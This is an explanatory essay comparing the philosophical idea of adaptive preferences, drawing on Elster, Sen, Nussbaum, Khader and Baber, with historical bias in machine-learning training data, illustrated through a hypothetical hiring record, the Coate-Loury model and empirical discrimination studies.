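# Historical bias in training data as a form of adaptive preference

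## Adaptive preferences and historical bias

An adaptive preference is a want that someone has formed or lowered in response to restricted options. In the standard examples, poverty, custom or discrimination has kept people from schooling, equal pay or a marriage without violence for so long that they have stopped asking for it, and in some cases stopped wanting it. Philosophers and economists have argued about such wants since the early 1980s, because much of welfare economics uses what people want to measure how well they are doing.

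In machine learning, historical bias is a distortion that past injustice has left in the world, so even accurate data contain it. If employers turned women away from well-paid jobs for decades, an accurate list of the people in those jobs will include few women, and a model trained on it will tend to rate women as poor candidates.

Adaptive preferences and historical bias come from separate literatures, but both give reason to doubt that what people did under bad conditions shows what they want or ought to get.

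### The fox and the grapes

The term "adaptive preference" comes from the Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) used the fable, retold by La Fontaine, of a half-starved fox who cannot reach some ripe grapes and declares them too green to eat. He used it to criticize the form of utilitarianism that judges a policy by how far it satisfies people's wants. As Elster notes in the title chapter, this view implies that keeping the fox from the grapes does not reduce his welfare, since he thinks them sour anyway. But he thinks them sour only because he has been excluded and is convinced that he will never get them, so his preference can hardly justify the exclusion.

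The fable is a slightly imperfect example of adaptive preference. Richard Holton notes in his preface to the 2016 edition that the fox is mistaken about a fact, because the grapes are not sour. The fox might instead have kept his beliefs accurate and stopped wanting grapes. Then he would have no error to correct, and better information about grapes would not help him.

Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from deliberate character planning, though both can bring a person's wants into line with what they can have. A Stoic or a Buddhist may decide that it is better to want only what is within reach, and then work at it. They knowingly act on a desire about their desires, which can be perfectly rational. The fox's wants instead change through a blind causal mechanism, which Elster calls a drive, that works "behind his back". LibreTexts' open textbook chapter *The capability approach and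 adaptive preferences* describes the trigger in Elster's account as cognitive dissonance, the painful tension of wanting something unreachable. Elster did not think character planning was easy, and he says in his preface that his earlier work had been too enthusiastic about how far people can choose who they are.

Two people may come to want the same modest things, one through reflection and the other through a process she never noticed. An observer who sees only their choices cannot tell which is which.

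Elster objects for two reasons to a utilitarian who counts adapted wants like any others. First, if people's wants adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so utilitarianism could not help choose between policies. Second, intuitively, the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he adapts to going without them.

Elster also proposed a test. If a person wants to do something and is free either to do it or not to do it, then necessity cannot have shaped the want. The test can rule out necessity's influence on some wants, but applying it requires knowing both what people chose and what else they could have chosen.

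### Why satisfied wants can mislead

Amartya Sen, the Indian economist and philosopher, came to a similar worry by studying poverty. His central case is the woman who does not desire some basic good because she has lived without it for so long, or because others have told her that it is not for people like her. His evidence includes a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, in which widows complained of ill health far less often than widowers. Unlike Elster's fox, which wanted the grapes before giving them up, many of the women Sen has in mind never formed the desire at all.

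Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher who developed these ideas alongside Sen, illustrates the problem with the lives of two Indian women whom she calls Vasanti and Jayamma. She describes them in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, a chapter of her book *Women and Human Development*.

Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot, something that came with leaving her own family for a husband's home. It never occurred to her that her husband was violating her rights. She later left him, and now spends much of her time helping other battered women report their cases and pressing the police to act. In a lecture, Nussbaum (2012) adds that Vasanti was uneasy about depending on a loan from her brothers, so she got her own bank loan with help from SEWA, an Indian organisation for self-employed women, and paid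 her brothers back.

Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion, and she did not protest. Her husband spent his earnings on himself while she supported the children and did the housework, and she did not see this as wrong. Yet she fiercely defended her bodily integrity, whereas Vasanti had for a time put up with being hit. A person can evidently adapt to unfair treatment in one part of life but not in another.

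In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum also met women who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme came to the village, they apparently felt no anger about their situation and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they petitioned the local government for water, electricity and a health visitor. The programme had increased their discontent, so it had made things worse if satisfaction is the only measure. But the women were pleased with the change and would not have chosen to go back.

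Nussbaum uses these cases against what she calls subjective welfarism, the view that all existing preferences count equally and that social choice should add them up. A consistent welfarist has to say that Jayamma's wage may stay as it is because she has accepted it, and that the Andhra Pradesh women did not need clean water as long as they did not agitate for it. This seems decisive against the crude version of the view, but few economists hold that version. Most would at least correct preferences for false beliefs and missing information. Nussbaum answers that such corrections either do too little or bring in a standard of their own. For example, SEWA showed women videos of other poor women doing unfamiliar work, and the viewers gained confidence. We call that an improvement in their preferences, but we would not if the videos had taught them to stay indoors. A purely formal account of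 well-informed choice cannot easily distinguish the two cases.

Nussbaum also disagrees with Elster. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she gave up the wish when she saw that it was out of reach. This fits the pattern of sour grapes, but there is nothing wrong with it. Short men who give up on professional basketball are usually better off too. Nussbaum argues that explaining why the kiln case is different requires a view about which goods people have a right to, and that Elster does not supply one. On her account, showing that a preference is adaptive is not enough to show that something is wrong with it. Someone has to say which goods are central, and critics say that feminists who do so are telling other women what to want. Nussbaum takes this objection seriously enough to also reject the opposite extreme, a "platonism" on which people's actual desires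 have no bearing on what is good for them.

Part of the quarrel arises because the term is ambiguous. In *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, Begon (2015) distinguishes the charge that a preference is an unreliable guide to the person's own interests from the charge that it is an unreliable guide to what justice entitles her to. Only the first charge casts doubt on her judgement. Jayamma may have been sensible not to waste energy on a wage she could not change, but her calm does not give her employer at the kiln the right to pay her less.

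### Khader's definition

Serene Khader, a philosopher who works on development and feminism, defines adaptive preferences without relying on the fox's psychology. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, it formed under conditions that do not favour basic flourishing, and we believe that the person might be persuaded to change it after scrutinising it and meeting better conditions. The preference need not be irrational or unconscious, and the person need not have devalued an option they once prized. Khader even avoids saying that the bad conditions cause the preference, because she does not want to present the women concerned as mere victims of their circumstances.

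The definition places the fault in a deficit of flourishing, which changes what an outsider has to check. Khader describes several ways an outsider can get this wrong. One is to mistake a choice for an all-things-considered preference when the person was making the best of a bad situation, which she calls psychologising the structural. Another is to overlook a trade-off that others have imposed. A woman who risks HIV infection rather than anger her husband may not want unprotected sex. She may be protecting her income and physical safety, having judged correctly that she cannot have everything.

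Khader allows that a rational choice can still come from an adaptive preference, in which case the conditions should change. The book's reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* asks why one should then speak of an adaptive preference at all, when the person has made a choice under bad conditions. The objection is fair, because a woman who no longer wants a better-paid job differs from a woman who wants the job but sees no way to get it, even if neither applies. Only the first has an adaptive preference in the sense of a want formed or lowered to fit her options.

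### How a model learns from labels

A supervised model is a program that learns to predict an outcome from past examples. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, give the example of a system for approving loans. The developers first collect facts about past borrowers, called features, such as income, occupation and debt history. They also choose a recorded outcome for the model to predict, called the label, such as whether the person repaid an earlier loan. With records of 1,000 people, they might train the model on 600, compare versions of it on 100, and hold back 300 for a final test.

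Training is a search for a function *f* that takes a person's features *x* and returns a guess at the label *y*. An earlier version of the framework, by Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, states the aim as making this quantity as small as possible:

E[ *J*( *f*(*x*), *y* ) ]

Here *J* is a loss function, which measures the gap between the guess and the label, and E is the average over the training data. In the simplest case the loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, so the average is the share of mistakes. Suppose that 30 of every 100 past borrowers with a certain profile repaid. If the model has no other information about them, it minimizes the average loss by predicting default for all 100, including the 30 who repaid. Many models return a score between 0 and 1 instead, and the developers choose the cut-off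 above which the bank lends.

The formula is the same however the label *y* came about. The label might be a user's click, an employer's hiring decision, or a loan repayment that depended partly on the borrower and partly on whether the local factory closed. In training, the only standard of success is how closely the model matches its labels.

### Historical bias, sampling and measurement

Suresh and Guttag think "biased data", a common explanation for a model's bad behaviour, is too broad a phrase to be useful because it covers several faults with different remedies.

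Some bias comes from how data is sampled. In one of Suresh and Guttag's examples, a medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women, because her data contained too few women who had had one. When she adds more such cases and retrains the model, its performance for women improves. Suresh and Guttag call this representation bias, and it can arise even in a random sample if a group is a small part of the population.

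Her colleague is hiring laboratory technicians and trains a model on résumés, using people's ratings of the candidates as labels. The model seldom rates women as suitable. He too collects many more examples of women, but the results don't change because the problem is measurement bias. He wanted to predict how well qualified candidates were, but his labels are people's opinions of how well qualified they were. If the raters marked women down, more ratings from the same source will only repeat the error.

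Historical bias can remain even after the sample and the labels are corrected. On Suresh and Guttag's definition, it arises even with perfect measurement and sampling, when the state of the world, past or present, makes a model built from it harmful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry gives an example from lending in the United States, where Black people on average earn less and own less than white people. A bank's model may therefore score Black applicants lower on average, even if it has no access to anyone's race and all its data are accurate. To the extent that earlier discrimination produced the wealth gap, a bank that acts on the scores may compound the earlier wrong.

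The 2019 version of the framework makes the role of values more explicit than the later one does. It describes historical bias as a misalignment between the world as it is and the values that a model is meant to encode and propagate. Suresh and Guttag call this a normative concern and give the example of an image search for "CEO". In 2018 women held 5 per cent of the chief executive posts at Fortune 500 companies, but more data cannot settle whether 5 per cent of the pictures should show women. Suresh and Guttag leave that judgement to the people with a stake in it, including those whom the results affect, and note that it may go against data that reflect the world perfectly.

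This is why the usual fixes fail. Collecting more data in the same way, or measuring more accurately, still produces data that reflect the same world. Suresh and Guttag suggest that developers might deliberately over-sample or under-sample some cases, so that the training data no longer reflect the world in the harmful respect. That may well be right, but developers then need some idea of what the data should look like, and they cannot get that from the data.

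### From the record to the want

It is hard to use people's preferences to decide whether a historical record needs repair, because the evidence about what they want often consists of the same record. If few women hold a certain kind of job because few want it, perhaps the record needs no repair, but the evidence that few want it is often that few hold it.

Inferring preferences from choices looks harmless on economists' revealed-preference approach, which Nussbaum associates above all with Paul Samuelson, because it treats a preference as just what a person's chosen action reveals. Nussbaum objects that this leaves no way to speak of wishes people never act on. Preferences read off actions also break basic rules of consistency, such as the rule that whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. And before anyone can call two actions consistent, they have to interpret them by appealing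 to some aim behind the choice. She finds more promise in the view of Sen and the economist Gary Becker, who treat preferences as real psychological states that explain choices only together with beliefs. Khader's warning about psychologising the structural also applies, because a choice can show at most how a person ranks the options she had, not the ones she lacked.

In Becker's example, from his 1992 Nobel address, employers and teachers believe that members of a minority are less productive. The members may then invest less in education and training, and so become less productive. Nussbaum thinks that a woman in this position still has an undistorted wish for a flourishing life, but that false beliefs have distorted her narrower preference for not getting much schooling. A dataset of qualifications and earnings from such a society could be completely accurate and still carry historical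 bias. Some of the people in it would have adaptive preferences, but whether the bias itself should be called one is a further question, since a dataset has no preferences.

A model trained on those data needs no theory of preference, since it only predicts labels. People apply such a theory when they interpret the result, as when an employer attributes a shortage of women to lack of interest, or a developer treats every click as a preference. If a complete and correct record shows that a group seldom took an option, what can these people infer about what its members want?

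## One hiring record, five possible histories

Suppose a record covers 100 men and 100 women who all have the schooling needed to train for the same well-paid job. The label is whether a person holds the job. Fifty of the men and 20 of the women hold it, and every entry is correct. The 50 men trained, wanted the job, applied and got it. The women's number could have come about in at least five ways.

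In a history of exclusion, 50 women were qualified and applied, and employers refused 30 of them. In a history of discouragement, 50 were qualified and wanted the job, but 30 did not apply because they expected a refusal. In a history of adapted wants, 50 were qualified, but 30 stopped wanting the job because it had been closed to women for so long. In a history of lost qualification, 50 wanted the job, but 30 never trained for it because they could see that training would not be worth it. Finally, the difference may be independent of history, so that only 20 women would have wanted the job in any case, even if 50 had the skills for it.

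| History | Women qualified | Women who want the job now | Women who applied | Women hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 50 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Discouragement | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Adapted wants | 50 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Lost qualification | 20 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Independent difference | 50 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A model that predicts the label from sex alone uses only the last column. If its loss is the squared gap between score and label, its score *p* for women has to minimize

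0.2(1 − *p*)² + 0.8*p*²

which is smallest at *p* = 0.2. The same calculation for men gives 0.5. The model therefore returns 0.5 and 0.2 in all five histories, and it is right about the record every time.

More columns would help distinguish some of these histories. Data on applications would identify exclusion, and data on training would identify lost qualification. Data on what women currently want, which employers rarely have, would identify discouragement. But adapted wants and independent difference would still have identical rows. They differ only in how the women's wants formed, so even a complete set of facts about the present might not distinguish them.

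### What the same correction does

Suppose a developer raises the women's score to 0.5, and the employer responds by offering the job to 30 more women. If women had been excluded, the offers go to qualified women who applied. If women had been discouraged from applying, the offers go to qualified women who would have applied had they expected a fair hearing. The employer has to find these women first, because a model that scores applicants has no data on people who didn't apply. In both cases, the correction restores what the women now want.

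If wants adapted, the same 30 offers go to women who would rather not have the job. Someone might argue that the women would change their minds on reflection, or that justice entitles them to the job whatever they think of it, but either argument overrides what they want now. If qualification was lost, the women would gladly accept but cannot yet do the work. An employer who hires them anyway is not selecting on present qualification, and one who pays for their training is addressing a lack of skills that changing the score cannot fix.

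If the difference is independent, the view that jobs should follow what people want gives no reason to change the score. Someone who holds that view might still favour more equal numbers for another reason, such as the effect on women's incomes, but they would be applying a different standard.

Real records probably mix these histories. If employers refused ten of the missing women, ten more never applied, and another ten lost interest, a single adjustment to the score would restore what some of the women wanted and override what others wanted.

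### Choosing the best of bad options

Discouragement and adapted wants are easy to confuse because in both cases qualified women do not apply. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) argues that writers on adaptive preference have widely confused the two.

Her argument depends on the difference between a preference and a desire. She thinks Nussbaum uses "desire" to mean a felt craving for one thing. A preference ranks one thing above another, and someone who has it is disposed to choose the first over the second, given all the relevant information. A woman can therefore prefer a better job to her own without craving it, or even having thought of it.

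Jayamma, the kiln worker, did not protest about her wage. Baber ranks her options as a better job without frustration, then her present job without frustration, then her present job with frustration. She can't get the first, so she takes the second and does not dwell on what she lacks. Vasanti would most have liked a home without beatings, but she believed she had to choose between a home with occasional beatings and no home. In fact her family would take her back, contrary to custom, and she left once she knew that. On Baber's reading, her ranking stayed the same and only her beliefs about what was possible changed. Neither woman's choice shows a deformed preference, because each took the best option she thought she had.

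Baber adds that people like Jayamma estimate their prospects from what happens to others in their position. A woman who did this with the 50/20 record would put her chance of the job at 20 in 100, as the model does. If training or applying takes a lot of time or money, she might reasonably decide against it, and the next record would look much like the last one.

The same point has a formal version in work on software that infers wants from behaviour. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled a person walking through a small town to find a meal. In one case a noodle shop is closed. If the walker thinks it is open, an odd route can be evidence that she wants noodles. If she does not think so, her route is equally likely whether she likes noodles or not. For a woman who has not applied for a job, Bayes' rule gives

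odds that she wants it, after seeing no application = prior odds × P(no application | wants it) / P(no application | does not want it)

If she is certain of refusal and applying has any downside, she won't apply whether or not she wants the job. Both probabilities are then 1, so the odds don't change and her silence is no evidence about what she wants.

Baber accepts that wants sometimes adapt. Her example is the Stockholm bank robbery of 1973, in which hostages grew attached to their captors and defended them even after being freed. The hostages did not seize the chance to escape, whereas the women in Nussbaum's stories took better options once they believed those options were real. Baber concludes that real adaptation is probably rare among poor women.

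This conclusion seems too strong. A woman who takes an option when it opens shows that she prefers it then, but her wants may have adapted earlier and recovered since. The conclusion also depends heavily on Baber's definition, which counts knowledge of other moral codes as relevant information. Much of what Nussbaum would call a changed want is therefore, for Baber, the discovery of an old one. For example, the share of Nigerian women who said that a husband could be right to beat his wife fell from 44 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2013. Baber suggests that many women in such surveys had been reporting the local rules rather than their own values, but the figures fit a change in values equally well. Her case is better for Vasanti, who on Nussbaum's own account thought the abuse was bad while she put up with it. Baber does at least show that the fact that someone didn't apply for a job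 is not enough evidence that their wants had adapted.

### Low expectations that confirm themselves

The women Baber describes want something but hold back from pursuing it. In the history of lost qualification, holding back also changes what people are able to do. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, built an economic model of how this can happen to a group that starts out the same as any other.

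In the model, every worker wants the better of two jobs, but only those who have trained can do it well. The cost of training varies from person to person, with the same spread in both groups. Employers see a worker's group and an imperfect signal of training, such as a test result, but not whether the worker has trained. They set a standard that the signal must meet, and the fewer workers they expect to have trained in a group, the higher the standard they set for it. Workers anticipate the standard and train only if the improvement in their chances of getting the better job is worth the cost.

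Let π be the share of a group that employers believe to be qualified, *s*\*(π) the standard they then set, β(*s*) the expected gain from training when the standard is *s*, and *G*(*c*) the share of workers whose training costs *c* or less. Employers' beliefs confirm themselves when

π = *G*( β( *s*\*(π) ) )

The right-hand side is the share of workers who train when employers believe that share is π. More than one value of π can solve the equation, so employers may believe that a larger share of men than women train and be correct about both groups.

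Coate and Loury work through a case in which the test has three results: pass, fail and unclear. This case can produce the 50/20 record under the following assumptions. The better job is worth 0.5 to a worker, and workers' training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The result is unclear for 36 per cent of trained workers and 10 per cent of untrained ones; all other trained workers pass and all other untrained ones fail. A bad appointment costs an employer twice what a good one brings in, so employers appoint only people who are at least two-thirds likely to be qualified.

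If employers give men the benefit of the doubt after an unclear result, training raises a man's chance of the job from 10 to 100 per cent. That is worth 0.45 to him, so 45 men in 100 train. If employers turn away women with unclear results, training raises a woman's chance from 0 to 64 per cent. That is worth 0.32 to her, so 32 women in 100 train. About 75 per cent of the men with unclear results are then qualified, compared with 63 per cent of the women. These figures fall on either side of two-thirds, so employers have reason to keep treating men and women differently. About 50 men in 100 and 20 women in 100 get the job.

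The gap of 30 has three parts. Thirteen more women would have trained if they had faced the same terms as men, 11 or 12 trained women were rejected after an unclear test, and five or six untrained men were hired because they got the benefit of the doubt. Lost qualification and exclusion therefore occur together, although no employer is wrong about the averages. An employer who attributes the difference to women's nature is mistaken, but the outcome does not depend on that mistake. Even an employer who understands all of this cannot change the outcome alone, because workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet.

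Requiring employers to appoint both groups at the same rate sometimes breaks the pattern. Coate and Loury show that it does so if the test reveals little about training, or if training costs the average worker more than it could ever be worth. The numbers above meet the second condition, since training is worth at most 0.45 and costs 0.5 on average. Employers would end up with the same opinion of both groups, though that opinion might be low.

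The rule can backfire where training pays better and the disadvantaged group is small. The cheapest way for employers to comply may be to appoint some members of that group who failed the test, which gives the group less reason to train. In Coate and Loury's example, if 70 per cent of the favoured group trains, the share in the other group can settle at 30 per cent, and employers continue to believe, correctly, that its members are less likely to be trained.

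Laboratory results are mixed. Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, easily reproduced the good outcome but not the bad one, because participants invested more than the theory predicts. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, first induced discrimination between workers and then subsidised firms for hiring the disadvantaged group. Discrimination almost disappeared during the subsidy but returned to its initial level afterwards, though the gains lasted somewhat longer after a long subsidy. A choice made in a laboratory session is also a poor proxy for years of schooling.

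### Evidence that could separate the histories

The most direct evidence of exclusion comes from audit studies, in which researchers send employers fictitious applications, vary the applicant's sex at random and count the replies. *Gender composition predicts gender bias* (Galos and Coppock, 2023) reanalysed 57 of these studies. It estimates that being a woman lowers the chance of a positive reply by about 3 percentage points in an occupation with no women and raises it by about 5 in an occupation with only women. *Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) found a similar pattern in 37 American studies with 243,202 applications, and no significant gap overall. White women had an advantage in female-dominated jobs that Black women did not clearly share.

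Audits send employers fictitious applications from men and women with the same qualifications on paper, so they cannot detect women who stayed away, lost interest or never trained. Galos and Coppock add that audits do not reveal why employers favour one sex, rarely cover promotions, and miss discrimination after the first reply. An audit of today's employers also does not establish what earlier employers did when the record was being created.

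Women's expectations of bias may also be out of date. According to *On the trajectory of discrimination* (2023), which combines 85 field audits, bias against women in male-typed and mixed jobs had disappeared by 2009 and may since have reversed slightly. This is hard to reconcile with the penalty Galos and Coppock found, though their figure is for occupations with no women at all and pools about four decades of studies. Scientists and laypeople who were asked to forecast the trend both overestimated how much bias against women remained. A woman who shares their expectation might avoid an employer who would now hire her, and an audit of that employer would find no bias.

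Another approach is to ask people why they did not apply, as lending surveys do with discouraged borrowers. In *Do Women Choose Different Jobs from Men?*, Barbulescu and Bidwell (2012) studied the job searches of MBA students. They found that women applied less often than men to finance and consulting, and they trace part of the difference to a preference for jobs with better work-life balance, part to weaker identification with stereotypically masculine jobs, and part to lower expectations of an offer. Yet they found no evidence that women who applied were less likely to get an offer.

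The low expectations point to discouragement. The other two reasons could reflect either adapted wants or an independent difference, because a student can report that she does not see herself in finance without knowing whether she would if half its staff were women. Elster's fox would likewise have told a survey that he did not want the grapes. A sample of MBA students also leaves out women who never reached business school.

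Courts face the same problem when employers argue that a group was simply not interested, as Sears did about women and commission sales. In the *Wards Cove* case, minority workers at two salmon canneries testified that they had thought it pointless to apply for better-paid jobs because of nepotism, word-of-mouth recruiting, and segregated housing and dining. The US Supreme Court answered that nobody had shown that many of them would have applied without those practices. Schultz and Petterson (1992), in *Race, Gender, Work, and Choice*, object that people's interest in a job, and the sources of that interest, cannot be directly measured or proved.

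Sometimes, though, an option opens and researchers can watch what people do. On one Chinese job board, employers could state which sex they wanted. Kuhn, Shen and Zhang (2018), in *Gender-Targeted Job Ads in the Recruitment Process*, estimate that a request for men lowered women's share of the applicants by 15 percentage points. On 1 March 2019 the board removed all such requests. Kuhn and Shen (2023), in *What Happens When Employers Can No Longer Discriminate in Job Ads?*, found that women's share of callbacks for jobs that had asked for men rose by 61 per cent, mainly because many more women applied. They report that a woman's chance of a callback once she had applied hardly changed.

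The women responded too quickly to have retrained first, and a want that had faded over years would probably not return in a day, so discouragement is the best explanation for most of the new applications. We can infer less about the women who still did not apply. The jobs that became more mixed were disproportionately low-paid and were not the ones most strongly associated with one sex, so the kind of job in the 50/20 record changed least. Some of the remaining women may not have wanted those jobs, and others may have lacked the training. Still others may have wanted them but doubted that anything had changed, since, as Baber points out, people who have long been refused have good reason not to believe the first offer.

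## Is historical bias an adaptive preference?

The case for calling historical bias an adaptive preference has four premises:

1. When an option stays closed to a group for long enough, its members seek it less, and some come to want it less.
2. Their behaviour enters the record.
3. Developers train a model on the record, and the people who use the model take its output as evidence of interest or merit.
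4. When they act on that output, the option stays closed, and the next record looks like the last.

If all four are true, a past constraint comes back in each new record as if it were a want.

Few authors draw this comparison. The clearest example is *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), in which the philosopher Iason Gabriel considers, among other options, aligning AI systems with the preferences that people reveal through their behaviour. He objects that such preferences adapt. People who have had few opportunities may want less because they have wrongly concluded that they are entitled to no more. A system that responds to what they want could then act on data that reflect "entrenched discrimination". Gabriel thus treats adaptation as one way that discrimination gets into data, which leaves open whether all of discrimination's effects on data are adaptations.

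### Women leaders and girls' aspirations

The first premise is easy to support where it concerns what people seek. When the Chinese job board removed employers' requests for men, many more women applied. Showing that people also come to want less is harder, because researchers need an option that opened for some people and stayed closed for others, for reasons unrelated to what either group wanted.

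Something close to this happened in India, where a 1993 law reserved the leadership of randomly selected village councils for women. Beaman, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls*, used the law as a natural experiment, with 8,453 surveys of adolescents aged 11 to 15 and their parents in 495 villages. They compared villages that had a reserved post for two election cycles with villages that had never had one. In the reserved villages, the gap between aspirations for boys and for girls was 20 per cent smaller among parents and 32 per cent smaller among adolescents. The gender gap in schooling had disappeared, and girls spent less time on household chores.

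In a hypothetical village where 50 in 100 boys and 20 in 100 girls hope for a certain career, closing the gap by 32 per cent would mean that about ten more girls hoped for it, if all the change came from the girls. The remaining gap of 20 might be girls whose aspirations some other restriction was holding down, or girls who would never have wanted that career. The experiment therefore gives a rough minimum for how far aspirations in the villages studied had adapted, but no maximum.

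Baber would probably object that a girl may have liked the idea of a career all along and mentioned it only once it seemed possible. A survey of aspirations cannot fully rule this out. But the girls also stayed in school longer, so their behavior changed as well as their answers.

Using this study to support the premise is also complicated, because Beaman and colleagues found no evidence that young women's job opportunities had improved. The careers the girls now hoped for were apparently no more open to them than before. The study mainly credits a role-model effect, as the girls had grown up seeing a woman in charge. If people's wants respond to what they see others like them doing, then a model that keeps women rare in a job may affect girls who never encounter the model.

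Other evidence points the same way but is weaker. *Policies and interventions to remove gender-related barriers to girls' school participation*, a systematic review, describes a study by Jensen and Oster that followed women in five Indian states from 2001 to 2003 as cable television reached their villages. Attitudes became more egalitarian and fewer girls dropped out of school, while boys' dropout did not fall significantly. But villages did not get cable at random, and Jensen and Oster thought more research was needed to establish why the changes happened. In Brazil, according to *Can role model women in politics help married women reduce suicides?*, electing women as mayors led to more women in well-paid posts in public organisations but not in private ones. The mayors appointed many of these women's superiors, so this is better evidence that women's opportunities grew than that their preferences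 changed.

Psychologists have also found that making a choice can change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people valued an option more after picking it and the rejected option less. This happened most often when the initial preference was weak or uncertain, as a teenager's interest in a distant career might well be. If she picks something else because that career looks hopeless, she may later sincerely prefer what she picked.

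### The employer's preference in the label

The second premise has a more serious problem. Whether someone holds a job depends on both her decision to apply and an employer's decision to hire her. In the history of exclusion, 50 women applied and employers refused 30, so the women's behaviour explains none of the gap. If the label reflects anyone's preference, it reflects the employers', and that preference is not adaptive because nobody had restricted the employers' options.

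Gabriel treats adapted preferences and preferences about other people as separate problems. A system that simply counts preferences about other people can restrict those people's freedom. An employer's wish not to hire women is a preference of this second kind.

Some labels, such as an application or a click, record what the person herself did, while others, such as an admission or a loan approval, record a gatekeeper's decision. A repayment records the borrower's behaviour, but only for borrowers whom a lender had already accepted. On a dating app, a swipe can play both roles, because it may accurately record what the user wants and also restrict the person whose profile the app then stops showing. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises research which found that such apps learn from choices marked by deep racial bias, and that people often regard this bias as merely a personal preference.

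The best reply is that refusals also affect people who weren't refused themselves. Suppose employers hire 20 women in every generation, and the number who want the job but don't get it falls by a third each generation, as daughters learn from what happened to their mothers. The figures would then be as follows.

| Generation | Women who want the job | Women hired | Women who want it in vain |
|---|---|---|---|
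| First | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Second | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Third | 33 | 20 | 13 |
| Fourth | 29 | 20 | 9 |

The label is the same in every generation, but adapted wants gradually replace exclusion as the reason for it. If everyone who wants the job applies, refusals fall from 30 to 9 even though employers are no fairer, and an employer could present the fall as progress. The rate of one third is invented, and the real rate might be close to zero in some occupations. Even so, the reply shows how a record that began with employers' preferences can end up containing women's adapted ones, though not that any particular record has.

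### Models that reverse the bias

The third premise is true only if a model trained on a biased record will be biased in the same direction. Rambachan and Roth dispute this in *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019). They study cases in which only the people a decision-maker selected have labels. If police officers search Black people on weaker grounds than other people, they will find contraband on a smaller share of the Black people they search. A model trained on those searches to predict contraband will therefore give Black people lower risk scores, and the more biased the officers were, the lower those scores will be.

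The same thing could happen in the history of exclusion. Suppose that 30 of the 50 qualified men and 30 of the 50 qualified women would do the job very well. Employers hire all 50 men, of whom 60 per cent do very well. They hold women to a higher standard and hire 20, all from the 30 who would do very well. A model trained on the records of past employees to predict who will do the job very well would then give women a score of 1 and men a score of 0.6. A model that predicts who gets hired would still give women 0.2 and men 0.5.

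The reversal happens only if employers knew something about the women's ability that is missing from the data. If they had turned away 30 women at random, about 12 of the 20 they hired would do very well. That is also 60 per cent, so the scores would be equal.

So the third premise is true of some labels and false of others, and developers choose the label. Their incentives may not favour the better choice. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) compares an algorithm that reverses the bias with one that builds it in and so gives disadvantaged applicants lower scores. It finds that the first is better for a firm when prejudice in the training data is fairly low, and the second is better when prejudice is higher. In that model at least, firms have no profit motive to reverse the bias where it is worst.

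### Loops that need no change of wants

The fourth premise has good support. Lehman (2023) points out in *Machine Love* that systems built on revealed preferences assume that people's choices are optimal, and so reinforce what people already do whether or not they later approve of it. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) notes that data produced by biased decision-makers and algorithms may sustain a discriminatory equilibrium, though it leaves modelling this to later work. Coate and Loury's job market is an example of such an equilibrium.

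However, a feedback loop can run without changing what anyone wants. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, describes a recommender system that shows too few works made by and for minorities. Even users who would choose these works don't find them, so ratings stay low, sales suffer, and the authors cannot fund their next work, although the audience still wants the same things. A developer who sees the same gap across many records therefore cannot conclude that people have lost interest.

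### A pattern without a psychology

Elster's fox changed its mind to escape the tension of wanting something out of reach. A model has no such tension, and it never wanted to rate women highly. Training only reduces the gap between its scores and the labels. So on Elster's account, the model cannot have an adaptive preference.

Khader's definition could support the comparison, because it rests on flourishing and scrutiny, not on a hidden mechanism. Like the preferences she describes, a model's low scores for women formed under bad conditions and would rise if developers retrained the model on records from a fairer labour market.

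Historical bias resembles an adaptive preference, but only partly. A model has no flourishing of its own, so its scores can harm only the people it rates. Retraining also differs from scrutiny, because a retrained model fits whatever the new labels are, whereas a woman who sees that an option is open can consider it and decide that she still does not want it.

Some philosophers would narrow the definition instead. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* argues that adaptive preferences are psychological traits, and that a choice forced by limited options does not count as one. Its example is a mother who cannot feed her daughter and sees marriage to a financially stable man as the way to keep the girl alive. If that is right, even the discouraged women in the 50/20 record have no adaptive preference, let alone the model.

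The model itself is better described as an oppressive thing, an idea Stinson takes from Liao and Huebner. An oppressive thing meets three conditions: it has a bias in the same direction as an oppressive system, that system caused the bias, and the thing's psychological or social influence in turn supports the system. In the history of exclusion, a hiring model that gives women a score of 0.2 meets the first two conditions. It meets the third if its scores lead women to stop applying, or keep them out of jobs where girls would have seen them. Any adaptive preferences belong to the people in the record, and this description doesn't require the model to want anything.

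### From the group to the individual

Suppose women's preferences have adapted to their limited options, and 20 out of 100 women want a certain job. A model whose only input is sex will give all 100 a score of 0.2, including a woman who has trained for years and wants only that job. The score is accurate for the group but doesn't describe any individual woman, because each one either wants the job or doesn't.

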